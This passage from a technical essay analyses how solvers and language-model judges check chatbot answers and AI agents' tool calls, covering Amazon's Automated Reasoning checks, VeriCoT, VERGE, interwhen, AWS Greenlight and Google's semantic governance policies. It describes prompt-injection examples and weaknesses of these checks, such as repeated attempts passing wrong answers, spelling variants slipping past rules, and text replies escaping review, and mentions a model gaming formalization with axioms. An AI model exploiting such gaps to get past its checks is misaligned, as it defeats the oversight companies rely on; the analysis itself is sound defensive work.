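Model 3's formula makes refunds due in more cases, so it entails the other one. The 24-hour version gets a confidence of 3/3, and the 48-hour version gets 1/3. By default, the checker gives a verdict only on pairs with full confidence and reports the others as ambiguous. Here it would return one valid and one ambiguous finding. A company that approved the answer because of the valid finding could promise a refund that isn't due, so it should require every finding to be valid.

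The checker tests for these outcomes in order:

| Verdict | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | abstain |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | abstain |
| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables for the text | abstain |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model | abstain |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion | fail |
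| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion | pass |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | abstain |

The service reports these findings but doesn't block anything, so the company has to decide what to do with each.

A valid finding also covers only what the policy model's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the model has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is fake, the check may find this statement valid.

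### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues tested the checker on questions about 59 policy documents, using policy models that nobody had vetted. They started from answers that human annotators had labelled and made wrong versions by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve, including 14 to questions that the documents don't answer. They ran the checker on each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

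They define their main measure as

soundness = 1 − wrong answers approved / all decisions

The checker approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. It approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%.

The researchers chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%, so the researchers also report recall. Among approvals alone, 10 of the 179 in this test were wrong, or about one in 18.

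Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are wrong, which was a third in the test. If a chatbot gave wrong answers only 1% of the time, a checker that approved everything would reach 99% soundness.

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch post. Accuracy usually means the share of verdicts that are right. By that measure, the checker scored 42.4% in this test because it failed to approve most of the correct answers.

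### A thousand answers

The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical chatbot that gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which break the policy. The judges are language models that read the policy and the answer, and the single judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. SelfCheckGPT checks for inconsistencies between several sampled responses, and LINC is the translation system from 2023.

| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Correct answers not approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
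|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 2 | 134 | 766 | 1.3% |
| Amazon, one translation | 5 | 252 | 648 | 1.9% |
| Three judgments agree | 5 | 291 | 609 | 1.8% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 9 | 495 | 405 | 1.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21 | 777 | 123 | 2.7% |
| LINC | 0 | 60 | 840 | 0.3% |

With three translations, Amazon's checker leaves 864 answers unapproved, of which 98 are wrong. The 864 include both rejections and abstentions, which An and colleagues group as "not valid" without publishing the split. If a person had to review all 864, the checker would save only about an eighth of the reviewing.

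The last column shows a smaller advantage for the solver than the headline figure does. Approvals from Amazon's strictest setting are wrong 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a judge with extended thinking, and that difference may be due to chance. The ten false passes came from three runs over the same answers, so they could involve as few as four different answers. Amazon's checker approves fewer wrong answers mainly because it approves fewer answers overall. At this violation rate, the judge would also meet Amazon's target of 99% soundness while approving nearly four times as many correct answers.

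LINC's approvals are the most reliable, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. All of these figures come from mechanically altered answers, and An and colleagues point out that real chatbots make other mistakes. Both the translators and the judges have probably improved since.

The judges made slightly fewer wrong approvals when they read Amazon's formal rules instead of the original document. In a test with 1,566 decisions, wrong approvals on which three judgments agreed fell from 26 to 18, but correct approvals also fell, from 304 to 259. So part of the benefit of writing rules formally may not require a solver.

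*Position* (2026) argues that learned judges accept too many wrong answers to certify anything, while a system that translates text into formulas and passes them to a solver still has a sound check. That soundness applies to the step from formulas to verdict, but not to the translation or the policy model.

### Why agreement does not remove shared errors

Requiring three translations to agree cut the false passes from 27 to 10. With one translation, the checker approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.8%. If three models made such errors independently, all three would approve the same wrong answer with a probability of

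0.048³ ≈ 0.0001

and the test would have produced about 0.06 false passes. It produced 10. Agreement also cost nearly half of the correct approvals, which fell from 317 to 169.

One reason is that the models can all misread a phrase in the same way. If all three take "the next day" to mean at most 24 hours, the unjustified refund passes with a confidence of 3/3.

They also rely on the same variable descriptions, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of a variable for notice doesn't specify whether weekends count, all three models may make the same wrong assumption. And if the policy model has no variable for a fake doctor's note, none of the three can represent it.

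Comparing the translations cannot catch errors in the rules. All three translations go to the same policy model, so a rule with "and" in place of "or" affects them equally, and adding more translators would not help. Vetting the rules would help, but nobody had done so, and some of the ten false passes probably come from such errors.

### Revising an answer until it passes

The checker's findings can also help a chatbot correct its answers. For a satisfiable answer, a language model can use the solver's two situations to add the missing condition. On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Revision worked for 69% of satisfiable answers but only 25% of ambiguous ones, where the problem was often in the policy model.

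Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of a false pass, the rate in the main test, the chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts would be about one in six. On the 14 questions that the documents don't answer, Amazon's checker approved an answer to one after up to ten revisions. An ensemble of three judges approved answers to nine, and three other judging methods each approved answers to all 14. The solver-based check seems much less likely to pass a wrong answer after repeated attempts, though 14 questions are too few for a reliable rate.

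### Early evidence from car requirements

Amazon's three translators all use one fixed list of variables. Gupte and Ramesh (2025), at General Motors, worked without one in *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-generated Outputs for Requirement Verification*. They wanted to check test scenarios that a language model writes from requirements for cars. A small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, translated each text into the language of the Lean proof assistant. It named the same quantity differently each time, so the researchers matched the variables by hand before the model tried to prove the two translations equivalent. For "the vehicle is in motion", it once wrote a yes-or-no variable and once a number for speed, and no solver can compare those unless someone specifies how they relate.

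In one of the paper's two experiments, the model proved that two seatbelt requirements were equivalent. But one requires a chime when the average speed is at least a set value, and the other when it is greater. If a car with its belts fastened averages exactly the set speed, only the first requires the chime. Faithful translations could not have been equivalent, so either the translation or the matching by hand must have lost the difference.

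In the other experiment, the requirement was to switch off the front passenger's seatbelt reminder when the belt is fastened. The generated scenario did this, but also covered unfastening the belt and whether anyone was in the seat. The model failed to prove the two equivalent, and Gupte and Ramesh took this to show that the scenario and the requirement were inconsistent. The two are not equivalent, but the scenario doesn't contradict the requirement, since the reminder switches off in both cases where the belt becomes fastened. A better test would be whether the scenario entails the requirement. A failed proof is also weak evidence of a difference, because a small model may miss a proof that exists.

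Gupte and Ramesh describe their work as preliminary. Even if both results had been right, they would have been weak evidence, because a method that works half the time would get both right a quarter of the time. The study does show that matching variables is laborious and can hide errors, which is useful to anyone building a larger system.

### Checking each step of an argument

Often there are no prepared rules to check against. When a language model answers a question step by step, its premises come from the question, a document and general knowledge. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into a formula and uses a solver to test whether it follows from the earlier formulas. If the step doesn't follow, a language model proposes premises that would support it. The solver then checks that these premises are consistent with the earlier formulas and that the step now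 follows.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with their parent. One step of the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This needs a premise that the text leaves out:

```
Step       age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
Premise    ∀x ∀y ( age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) )
```

The step follows because 2023 − 2005 is 18. The remaining steps use the document's rule to conclude that Charlie qualifies.

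A step can fail because it contradicts earlier statements, because the system finds no premises to support it, or because the system can't translate it. Missing support was the most common failure. Whether a step counts as contradictory or unsupported depends on which premises the model finds. The premise above doesn't contradict the claim "Charlie is at most 15", because a person who is at most 18 could be 12, though Feng and colleagues write that it would. Unless another premise puts Charlie's age above 15, the step only lacks support.

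Three different things could be right or wrong about Charlie's case:

| Result | In Charlie's case | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The step follows | He qualifies if the premises are true | The solver |
| The premises have support | The document contains the rule about age | A language model |
| The conclusion is true | He really is entitled to the benefit | Nothing in the system |

If the document is out of date, the conclusion can be false even if every step follows from well-supported premises. The conclusion can also be true when a step is unsupported. For example, nothing supports a step stating that Charlie is at most 15, but the conclusion is still true because he is under 21.

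A solver's check means little if the model can choose any premises. For the first step in the example, the system's premise is identical to the step. This is harmless because the question states both facts, but a model could support a baseless claim in the same way, much as GPT-5 added conclusions as axioms in the study of formalization gaming. *VeriCoT* uses a language model to catch such premises. The model judged 87–96% of the premises from texts to be grounded in them, and 84–93% of the common-sense premises to be acceptable, with the lowest figure for tax law. At that 84% rate, if a tax-law argument needed three common-sense premises and their faults were independent, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time.

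Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter's artificial problems and on tax and biomedical questions. The last column is derived from their other figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed, % | Right answers if it passed, % | Right answers if it didn't, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45 | 94 | 61 |
| Tax law | 15 | 87 | 79 |
| Biomedicine | 25 | 84 | 80 |

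The claim that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer holds for ProofWriter, where the text contains everything needed to solve a problem. In biomedicine, a pass raises the chance of a correct answer by only about four percentage points. Earlier methods passed even less of the reasoning. Without the step that finds missing premises, the system passed 3% of the reasoning in ProofWriter and biomedicine and under 1% in tax law.

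When the researchers gave the findings back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning, the share that passed rose to 60%, 25% and 33%. The share of right answers hardly changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 1.4 points in tax law and 0.6 in biomedicine. So the revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify. This helps readers because it gives them a list of the premises to accept or reject.

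Revision also left the rate of translation failures about the same. When a step fails, a user would like to know whether the reasoning or the translation is at fault. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a checker that produces a separate restatement of each step and flags any step whose restatement conflicts with the formal translation.

### When logic covers only part of an answer

Many answers mix claims that are easy to formalize for a solver, such as "the meeting is three days after the signing", with claims that aren't, such as "the painting is considered beautiful". *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and has a language model sort them. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to a solver, and the others go to a panel of five language-model judgments. On 54 test claims, including traps such as "the team gave 110% effort", the model sorted 94%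 correctly.

The model writes three formulas for each claim that goes to the solver, and at least two must be equivalent. This requirement is looser than Amazon's default, and all three formulas come from the same model, so shared errors are even more likely. If the formulas have syntax errors, the claim goes to the judges instead.

The solver also tests the claims together. In one example, six of eight students give reports over three days, one each morning and one each afternoon, and Olivia may not report in the afternoon. The model answered that Robert, George and Helen take the mornings. Each placement is possible alone, but together they fill every morning and force Olivia into an afternoon. The system looks for a small set of claims whose removal restores consistency, tells the model which they are, and asks for a new answer. On a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, accuracy was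 91.0% with this feedback and 72.5% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong.

The next table shows the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, with step-by-step reasoning but no checking, and with each of three versions of the system. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

| Test | No checking | Judges only | Solver for every claim | Full system |
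|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter | 52.4 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| Law school admission test | 87.8 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| BBEH | 38.4 | 41.7 | 50.2 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 30.5 |

The full system beats the judges alone by 21 points on ZebraLogic but only 4 points on FOLIO. Sending every claim to the solver does worst on the two mixed collections at the bottom. There, it forces general knowledge into formulas, and the solver rejects sound reasoning because some axiom is missing.

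The gain of more than 50 points on FOLIO probably overstates how much checking helped. The unchecked model scored 32%, while guessing among FOLIO's three labels would score about 33%. Much smaller models reached around 90% on a selection of FOLIO problems in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The baseline was probably faulty, perhaps because of how the model had to present its answers. The judges also used a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the improvement.

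Singh and colleagues attribute many failures to malformed code. Only about 30% of the formulas from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B were valid SMT-LIB, compared with over 90% from the larger models. Yet GPT-OSS-20B scored 89.2% on FOLIO with the full system, more than the large model. The solver probably contributed little to that score, since the system sends claims with malformed formulas to the judges.

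They also warn of "verified hallucinations", in which the solver proves a mistranslated claim. The system's scoring adds to the risk of misplaced trust. A claim that the solver proves gets 1.0, one that the judges support gets 0.9, one that is merely possible gets 0.7, and a contradicted claim gets 0. If m is the average over the claims and s their standard deviation, a measure of spread, the whole answer scores

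m · max( 0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01) )

and the system accepts it at 0.75 or above, provided the claims that are not individually contradicted are consistent with one another. An answer whose claims all rest on the judges' opinion scores 0.9, so it passes without a single proof. By the same formula, a long answer with 24 proved claims and one that the solver has shown to contradict the source scores 0.77 and also passes. Singh and colleagues recommend showing users which claims have a proof and which have only the judges' support. A company that uses such a system should also reject any answer with a contradicted claim, whatever its total score.

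## Checking plans and agent actions

A company can correct a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, but an agent that pays the refund has already moved the money. Small error rates also add up over a long task. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, who estimates that an agent with a 0.1% error rate succeeds only about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is

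0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. Real agents notice some of their errors, and many errors do no harm, so the estimate is probably too gloomy. Even so, it is a good reason to check actions one at a time, before they run.

### What a tool call already specifies

An agent acts by writing a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. Each argument has a type, such as a number or a piece of text:

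```
issue_refund(order = 4417, amount = 89.00, to = "gift card")
```

A chatbot might write "I've put the money on a gift card for you". To check that sentence, a translator has to work out which order it concerns and how much money was refunded. The tool call has both in separate fields. If the refund is $89 and company policy caps refunds at $80, the check is a single comparison, 89 ≤ 80, which is false. The program that pays the refund reads the same fields as the checker, so the two cannot interpret the amount differently.

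The translation step is far more reliable for agent tool calls than for prose. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) report no errors in extracting the relevant values from about 14,600 tool calls.

Somebody still has to translate the rule into a formal language, and a rule may depend on facts that the call doesn't contain, such as how the customer originally paid. An argument can also contain free text, like the body of an email, which is as hard to check as any other prose. Tools that run arbitrary commands are the worst case, because an agent with such a tool can send a file without calling `send_file`.

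### A rule about order

Many rules for agents concern the order of actions. Take "Never send the file before approval". Linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation from the tests of how well people read formal rules, can express this because its formulas describe sequences of steps. Besides G ("always") and F ("eventually"), it has these operators:

| Formula | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |

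| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step until then |
| p W q | p U q is true, or p stays true forever |

U is "until" and W is "weak until". The rule becomes

```
¬send W approve
```

A program can check this one step at a time, because p W q is equivalent to

```
q ∨ ( p ∧ X ( p W q ) )
```

If approval comes at the current step, the run satisfies the rule. If the agent sends the file first, the run breaks the rule. If neither happens, the same formula has to hold from the next step on, so the verdict stays open. Here are two runs with the same three actions:

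| Step | Run A | Verdict | Run B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draft | open | draft | open |
| 2 | approve | satisfied | send | violated |
| 3 | send | satisfied | approve | violated |

In run B, the approval comes too late to change the verdict. If the agent drafts the file and then abandons the task, the formula with W allows the run. With U in place of W, the run would break the rule because nobody ever approved the file.

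The formula doesn't specify which file must be approved, and the English sentence makes this easy to miss. If `approve` stands for any approval, an agent could get approval for the lunch menu and then send the payroll file. LTL has no variables for files, so each file needs its own pair of symbols, such as `send_payroll` and `approve_payroll`. The arguments of the tool calls identify the file, but whoever writes the rule has to think of using them.

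Other rules can't fail at any particular moment. "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" is written G(complaint → F reply). However long a customer has waited, the reply could still come, so a program monitoring the agent would never report a violation. The company has to set a deadline, such as ten steps or two days, before the rule can block anything.

### How well a model writes temporal formulas

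In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to translate requirements into LTL. They used 218,871 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and financial systems, and kept a tenth for testing. Each requirement comes with a list of what its symbols mean, such as p for "lane departure detected". The model rewrites the requirement in formulaic English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and an ordinary program converts this into G ( p → F q ).

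Another program then checks that the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, which means that at least one sequence of events meets it and at least one breaks it. In the test, 86.2% of the outputs were well-formed and passed this check, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. About two-thirds of the formulas that passed were therefore wrong. The check is weak because it never compares the formula with the requirement. All of these would pass:

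```
Correct            ¬send W approve
Wrong operator     ¬send U approve
Swapped actions    ¬approve W send
```

The formula with swapped actions forbids approval until the agent has sent the file, which is the opposite of the rule.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the errors that passed. In 41 of them, the model had grouped the parts of the formula wrongly, for instance by writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Suppose p is true at the first step, q and r are false, and q becomes true at the second step. The first formula is false, because p holds until q becomes true, but r is false at the first step. The second formula is true, because q is false at the first step, which makes q → r true there. Another 28 errors came from confusing temporal operators such as U and W.

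Training rewarded the model for formulas that were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, and reduced the reward when a formula needed repair. The model could have earned the full reward by writing the same valid formula every time, but the share of its formulas that were equivalent to the reference rose from 18.2% to 27.8%. This was probably because the model had already learned from correct examples and the rewards mainly removed simple errors. Repaired formulas were again less likely to match the reference (18.4%) than those that needed no repair (29.1%).

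The result is weak evidence of how well the best current translators perform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, scored about 15% with five examples in the prompt, and current models probably do much better. The test formulas are also more complex than most company rules; more than a quarter are nested at least nine levels deep. And if the references contain errors and ambiguities like those in FOLIO and MALLS, 27.8% is an underestimate. Even so, the gap between 86% and 28% is a good reason not to treat "verified" as "correct".

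### Preconditions, effects and false models

The approval formula can be checked against a list of actions alone. Other questions about a plan depend on what its actions do, and for these a checker needs a model of each action. Planning languages provide one. The best known is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which gives every action a precondition, the facts that must be true before it, and an effect, the facts that it changes. In slightly shortened form:

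```
(:action approve   :parameters (?f)
   :precondition (drafted ?f)
   :effect (approved ?f))

(:action edit      :parameters (?f)
   :precondition (drafted ?f)
   :effect (edited ?f))

(:action send      :parameters (?f)
   :precondition (approved ?f)
   :effect (sent ?f))
```

?f stands for any file. To check a plan, a program starts with the facts that are initially true. For each action, it tests whether the preconditions are among the current facts, then updates the facts with the effects. If a precondition is missing, the plan fails at that action.

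Suppose an agent at a company plans to draft a report, get a manager to approve it, edit it and send it. At this company, an approval covers only the version the manager has read.

| Action | Facts in the model | Facts in the company |
|---|---|---|
| draft | drafted | drafted |
| approve | drafted, approved | drafted, approved |
| edit | drafted, approved, edited | drafted, edited |
| send | precondition met | precondition not met |

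The checker accepts the plan, and its reasoning is valid, but the manager never saw the version that goes out. The mistake is in the description of `edit`, which should also have the effect `(not (approved ?f))`. With that effect added, the same checker would reject the plan at the last step. The LTL formula also fails to catch this error, since the agent did not send anything before approval.

A model of an action can also be wrong because the tool doesn't do what its name suggests. For example, an approval tool might return "approved" as soon as the request reaches the manager's inbox. Logical checks on the plan can't reveal this, so somebody has to test the tool.

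Step-by-step checks can work well when the model of the actions is exact, as it can be for a maze but rarely is for a company's software. In a maze, a move's precondition is that no wall is in the way, and its effect is a new position. Bhat and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B problems about following a path through a maze, with up to four attempts at each. It answered 97.9% correctly when a program checked its moves as it reasoned, and 88.8% when the same program checked only final answers. On problems about the layout of a map, the figures were 85.3% and 74.8%.

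### Turning a policy into checks on unfinished runs

The mazes were one test of interwhen, Bhat and colleagues' system for checking a model while it is working. Before the model starts, Claude Opus 4.7 turns each rule in a written policy into a short program and lists the tool calls that trigger it. During the run, each program returns true, false or unknown, much like the satisfied, violated and open verdicts on the approval rule.

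One policy for an online shop requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. When the agent tries to cancel an order, interwhen reads the refund target from the tool call and looks for the payment source earlier in the run. If the customer paid by credit card and the agent has chosen a gift card, the program returns false and sends the agent a description of the problem. The system allows the agent up to five corrections before it stops. Most checks run in parallel with the model's reasoning, and only calls that change something must wait for the result.

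If the payment source hasn't come up yet, the program returns unknown. The paper defines a run as compliant with the policy if no rule returns false, so an unknown result doesn't make the refund a violation. Accepting unknown is reasonable while the agent is still gathering information, but a company should require true before the agent makes the call that issues the refund.

The main test used 114 telecoms customer service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. Qwen3-30B attempted each task four times. In one version, it worked alone with all the customer's details from the start, and in the other it worked with a simulated customer. The table gives the average score in percent.

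| Checks | Agent alone | With simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| From the policy | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| From the policy and earlier runs | 71.1 | not reported |
| From the policy, earlier runs and the request | 87.7 | 55.3 |

For the agent working alone, the rules in the policy account for only about 10 of the 55 points gained. The largest gain came after the researchers studied some of the agent's runs and added rules that the policy lacked. For example, the policy allowed a top-up of at most 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Written policies can be incomplete in this way, though rules found by studying runs may fit the benchmark better than new tasks. The last row adds a small language model that reads the request and lists the tool calls it should lead to. This addition is useful, but it mainly catches unfinished work rather than broken rules.

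The same checks raised other models' scores. Working alone, GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 71.5% to 94.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 47.1% to 84.3%. On VitaBench, a harder benchmark, the larger GPT-5.4 rose only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

Vague rules caused problems because the generated programs implemented them cautiously. One such rule, from a safety benchmark, was to avoid calling tools before obtaining the necessary information. With checks based on the policy alone, the safety score rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, but the agent also became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

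Bhat and colleagues include a simple mathematical model of when checking helps. Suppose that an agent complying with the policy slips into a violation with probability s at each step, and that an agent in violation recovers with probability r. In the long run, slips and recoveries balance, so the agent complies for a share of

r / (r + s)

of the steps. With invented rates of 5% for slips and 10% for recoveries, that is about 67%. Now add a checker that catches 80% of violations, and suppose that its feedback fixes half of the ones it catches. The recovery rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the agent complies 89% of the time. But false alarms can undo the benefit. If the checker also objects to 30% of the compliant steps, and the agent responds to a false alarm by going wrong 80% of the time, the slip rate rises to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275. Compliance then falls to about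 60%, which is worse than with no checker.

The model assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent can't recover from emailing the wrong person, so interwhen holds such calls until the check is complete.

In a variant, the language model writes a formal specification in Lean, then the checking programs, then proofs that the programs match the specification, so people only have to compare the specification with the policy. The telecoms score was 83.8%, close to the 87.7% for Python programs that people had validated.

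### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services presented Greenlight, a commercial system of this kind that is available as a preview. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. An agent starts with no access to any tool or network destination, and the company decides which ones to allow. A language model drafts rules from materials that the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A solver looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Approved rules then run in a gateway between the agent and its tools, where the agent can't alter or bypass them.

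Part of this existed already. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a service that converts plain-language rules into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, and intercepts every tool call. In simplified form, a refund limit in Cedar is

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 80 };
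```

The gateway blocks everything that no rule permits, and AWS chose Cedar because people can read it and solvers can analyse it.

Frank Dickson, an industry analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), names three things that Greenlight adds. Its solver examines every order in which an agent could call its tools, its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and it finds permissions that are dangerous only in combination. For example, an agent that can both read the payroll and email outside addresses can leak everyone's salary, even though either permission may be fine by itself.

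A checker can track just the facts that matter to the rules, such as whether the agent has read the payroll. When two sequences of tool calls lead to the same facts, the checker needs to check what follows only once. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, whereas ten tools allow 10²⁰ sequences of 20 calls, far too many to list. Solvers can often handle large groups of these combinations at once.

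The conclusions depend on assumptions, which Dickson says are stated in AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes that a tool accurately reports what it did, so the proof doesn't cover cases where an identity check wrongly returns "verified". The solver can't determine who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact. A rule for one spelling of a value doesn't apply to other spellings. The access analysis covers only the gateway that the company names, and the agent might be able to reach a different one. Some checks end without a conclusion.

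Dickson argues more broadly that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not correct, as with version A of the meeting-room policy. Many company rules are known only to long-serving employees, so a language model that drafts rules from documents will miss them. Greenlight also proposes new rules based on records of the agent's recent activity, which may help fill the gaps. But a company that routinely accepts these proposals could end up with rules that permit whatever the agent tends to do.

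There is still no evidence that Greenlight works in practice. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to check that agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending rules. The launch reports give no figures for violations blocked, violations missed or legitimate calls stopped by mistake. The results for interwhen are relevant because its design is similar, but it is a different system and the results come from benchmarks. AWS has long used automated reasoning about access to its own cloud services, but that experience supports the solver more than the drafted rules.

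### A language model as gatekeeper

Google's semantic governance policies also check each tool call before it runs, but Google Cloud says they don't translate rules into a policy language. Instead, a language model reads the rule in plain English, along with the user's request, the conversation and the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Under one of Google's sample rules, "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less," the system should deny the $89 call at the start of this section.

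The model also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for. This is meant to stop attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. In Google's example, Jordan asks an agent to process new emails, and one from Sasha contains an instruction to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. An access rule might not stop the agent, since it may have permission to send email, but Jordan never asked it to forward anything.

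Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, reports that the preview began on 20 November 2026 and describes Google's main demonstration. In it, a finance agent has a rule that quarterly results may go only to addresses inside the company until their official release. The gatekeeper allows an email with the results to the company's controller. It denies an email with the results to an investor, copied to the employee's personal account, even though the employee asked for it. It also denies a call to delete draft forecasts because the instruction came from hidden text in a document.

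The demonstration illustrates the system's purpose but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. Google acknowledges that verdicts can vary and recommends a trial mode that records denials without enforcing them. It promised to report the system's performance on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, but had not done so when Faisal wrote. The system ignores replies that contain only text, so an agent that reveals the results in a chat message would escape the check. It also doesn't cover streaming, in which a model sends its reply piece by piece, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming.

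### Formal rules or a judge for each call

| | Greenlight | Google's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's role | Drafts rules before use | Judges every call |
| Suitable rules | Amounts, permissions, order of actions | Almost anything expressible in English |
| Same call in the same situation | Same verdict | Verdict may vary |
| Typical error | Wrong or missing rule, false model of a tool | Misjudged call |
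| Before deployment | Solver searches for conflicts and unsafe sequences | Trial run on real calls |

Google's design accepts a much wider range of rules. To apply the earnings rule, a checker has to recognize that an attachment contains quarterly results, whatever the file's name. A formal rule can use only the facts it receives, so somebody would have to label the file first. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says a person has to interpret the instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. A language model would at least return a verdict on such a rule, though nobody could prove the verdict was right.

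For the $80 limit, the formal rule is clearly better because it takes almost no compute and cannot get the comparison wrong. A capable model acting as a judge will rarely get it wrong, but its errors compound over many calls, just as Garman calculated for the agent's errors. If a judge wrongly denied 1% of legitimate calls, and its errors were independent, a task with 100 such calls would have only a 37% chance of finishing without a wrong denial.

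If a checker's verdict on the same call can vary, an agent also gets another chance each time it repeats a forbidden call. Repeating a call doesn't help against a formal rule, but changing the call might. If a rule forbids payments to "Acme Ltd", a payment to "ACME Limited" could pass. If the rule instead permits payments only to listed names, an unfamiliar spelling of a listed name would cause a wrong denial rather than a forbidden payment, which is a good reason to block everything that no rule permits.

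Instructions hidden in an email can't change how a solver evaluates 89 ≤ 80. A judge that reads the conversation may also read those instructions, and they could mislead it as well as the agent. However, a formal rule that lets an agent delete drafts allows the deletion whether the user or the attacker requested it, and only a check on the user's intent can distinguish the two cases.

A wrong formal rule affects every call it covers, but a company can find the mistake before the agent starts work. A judge's errors are scattered over individual calls, so a company can find them only by reviewing a sample of the judge's decisions.

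A company could use both systems and let a call through only if neither blocks it. Google presents its policies as an addition to ordinary access controls. The solver would check rules about amounts, recipients and the order of calls, and the judge would handle intent and anything that depends on what a text means. The earnings rule would need both kinds of check, with a language model deciding whether an attachment contains quarterly results and a formal rule restricting where such files may go. If the model misses the results in a file called "notes", the formal rule will treat it as an ordinary file and let it leave the company.

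## What literal meaning leaves out

Even if the translation is faithful, the rules and facts are correct, and the solver makes no mistakes, a chatbot can still mislead people with replies that pass the check, because people take more from a sentence than its truth conditions. The effect of a written reply depends on what the reader concludes, whereas a payment has the same effect however an agent describes it.

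### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

*Layers of Interpretation* (Bender, Flickinger and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes sentence meaning, which comes from the words and grammar alone, from speaker meaning, which is what someone conveys by using the sentence on a particular occasion. "The shop closes at five" literally states when the shop closes, but a person who says it at ten to five probably means "hurry up".

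They argue that only sentence meaning is compositional. This means that a program can build it from a finite stock of words and rules, that each step uses only the parts it joins, and that later processing never has to undo the result. Speaker meaning also depends on common sense, the purpose of the conversation and what people assume about each other.

| Layer of meaning | Example | What the grammar contributes |
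|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | The agent emailed the client | All of it |
| Tense, modality, scope of negation | The fee may not apply | Part of it |
| What a pronoun refers to | The lawyer approved it | Limits on the options |
| What the sentence takes for granted | They forgot that they had voted | A starting point |
| What the speaker is trying to do | Hedging, claiming authority | Very little |

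"They forgot to vote" implies that they didn't vote, while "They forgot that they had voted" implies that they did. The grammar links the forgetting to the voting in both sentences, but a solver can't infer whether anyone voted unless somebody adds a rule for each use of "forget".

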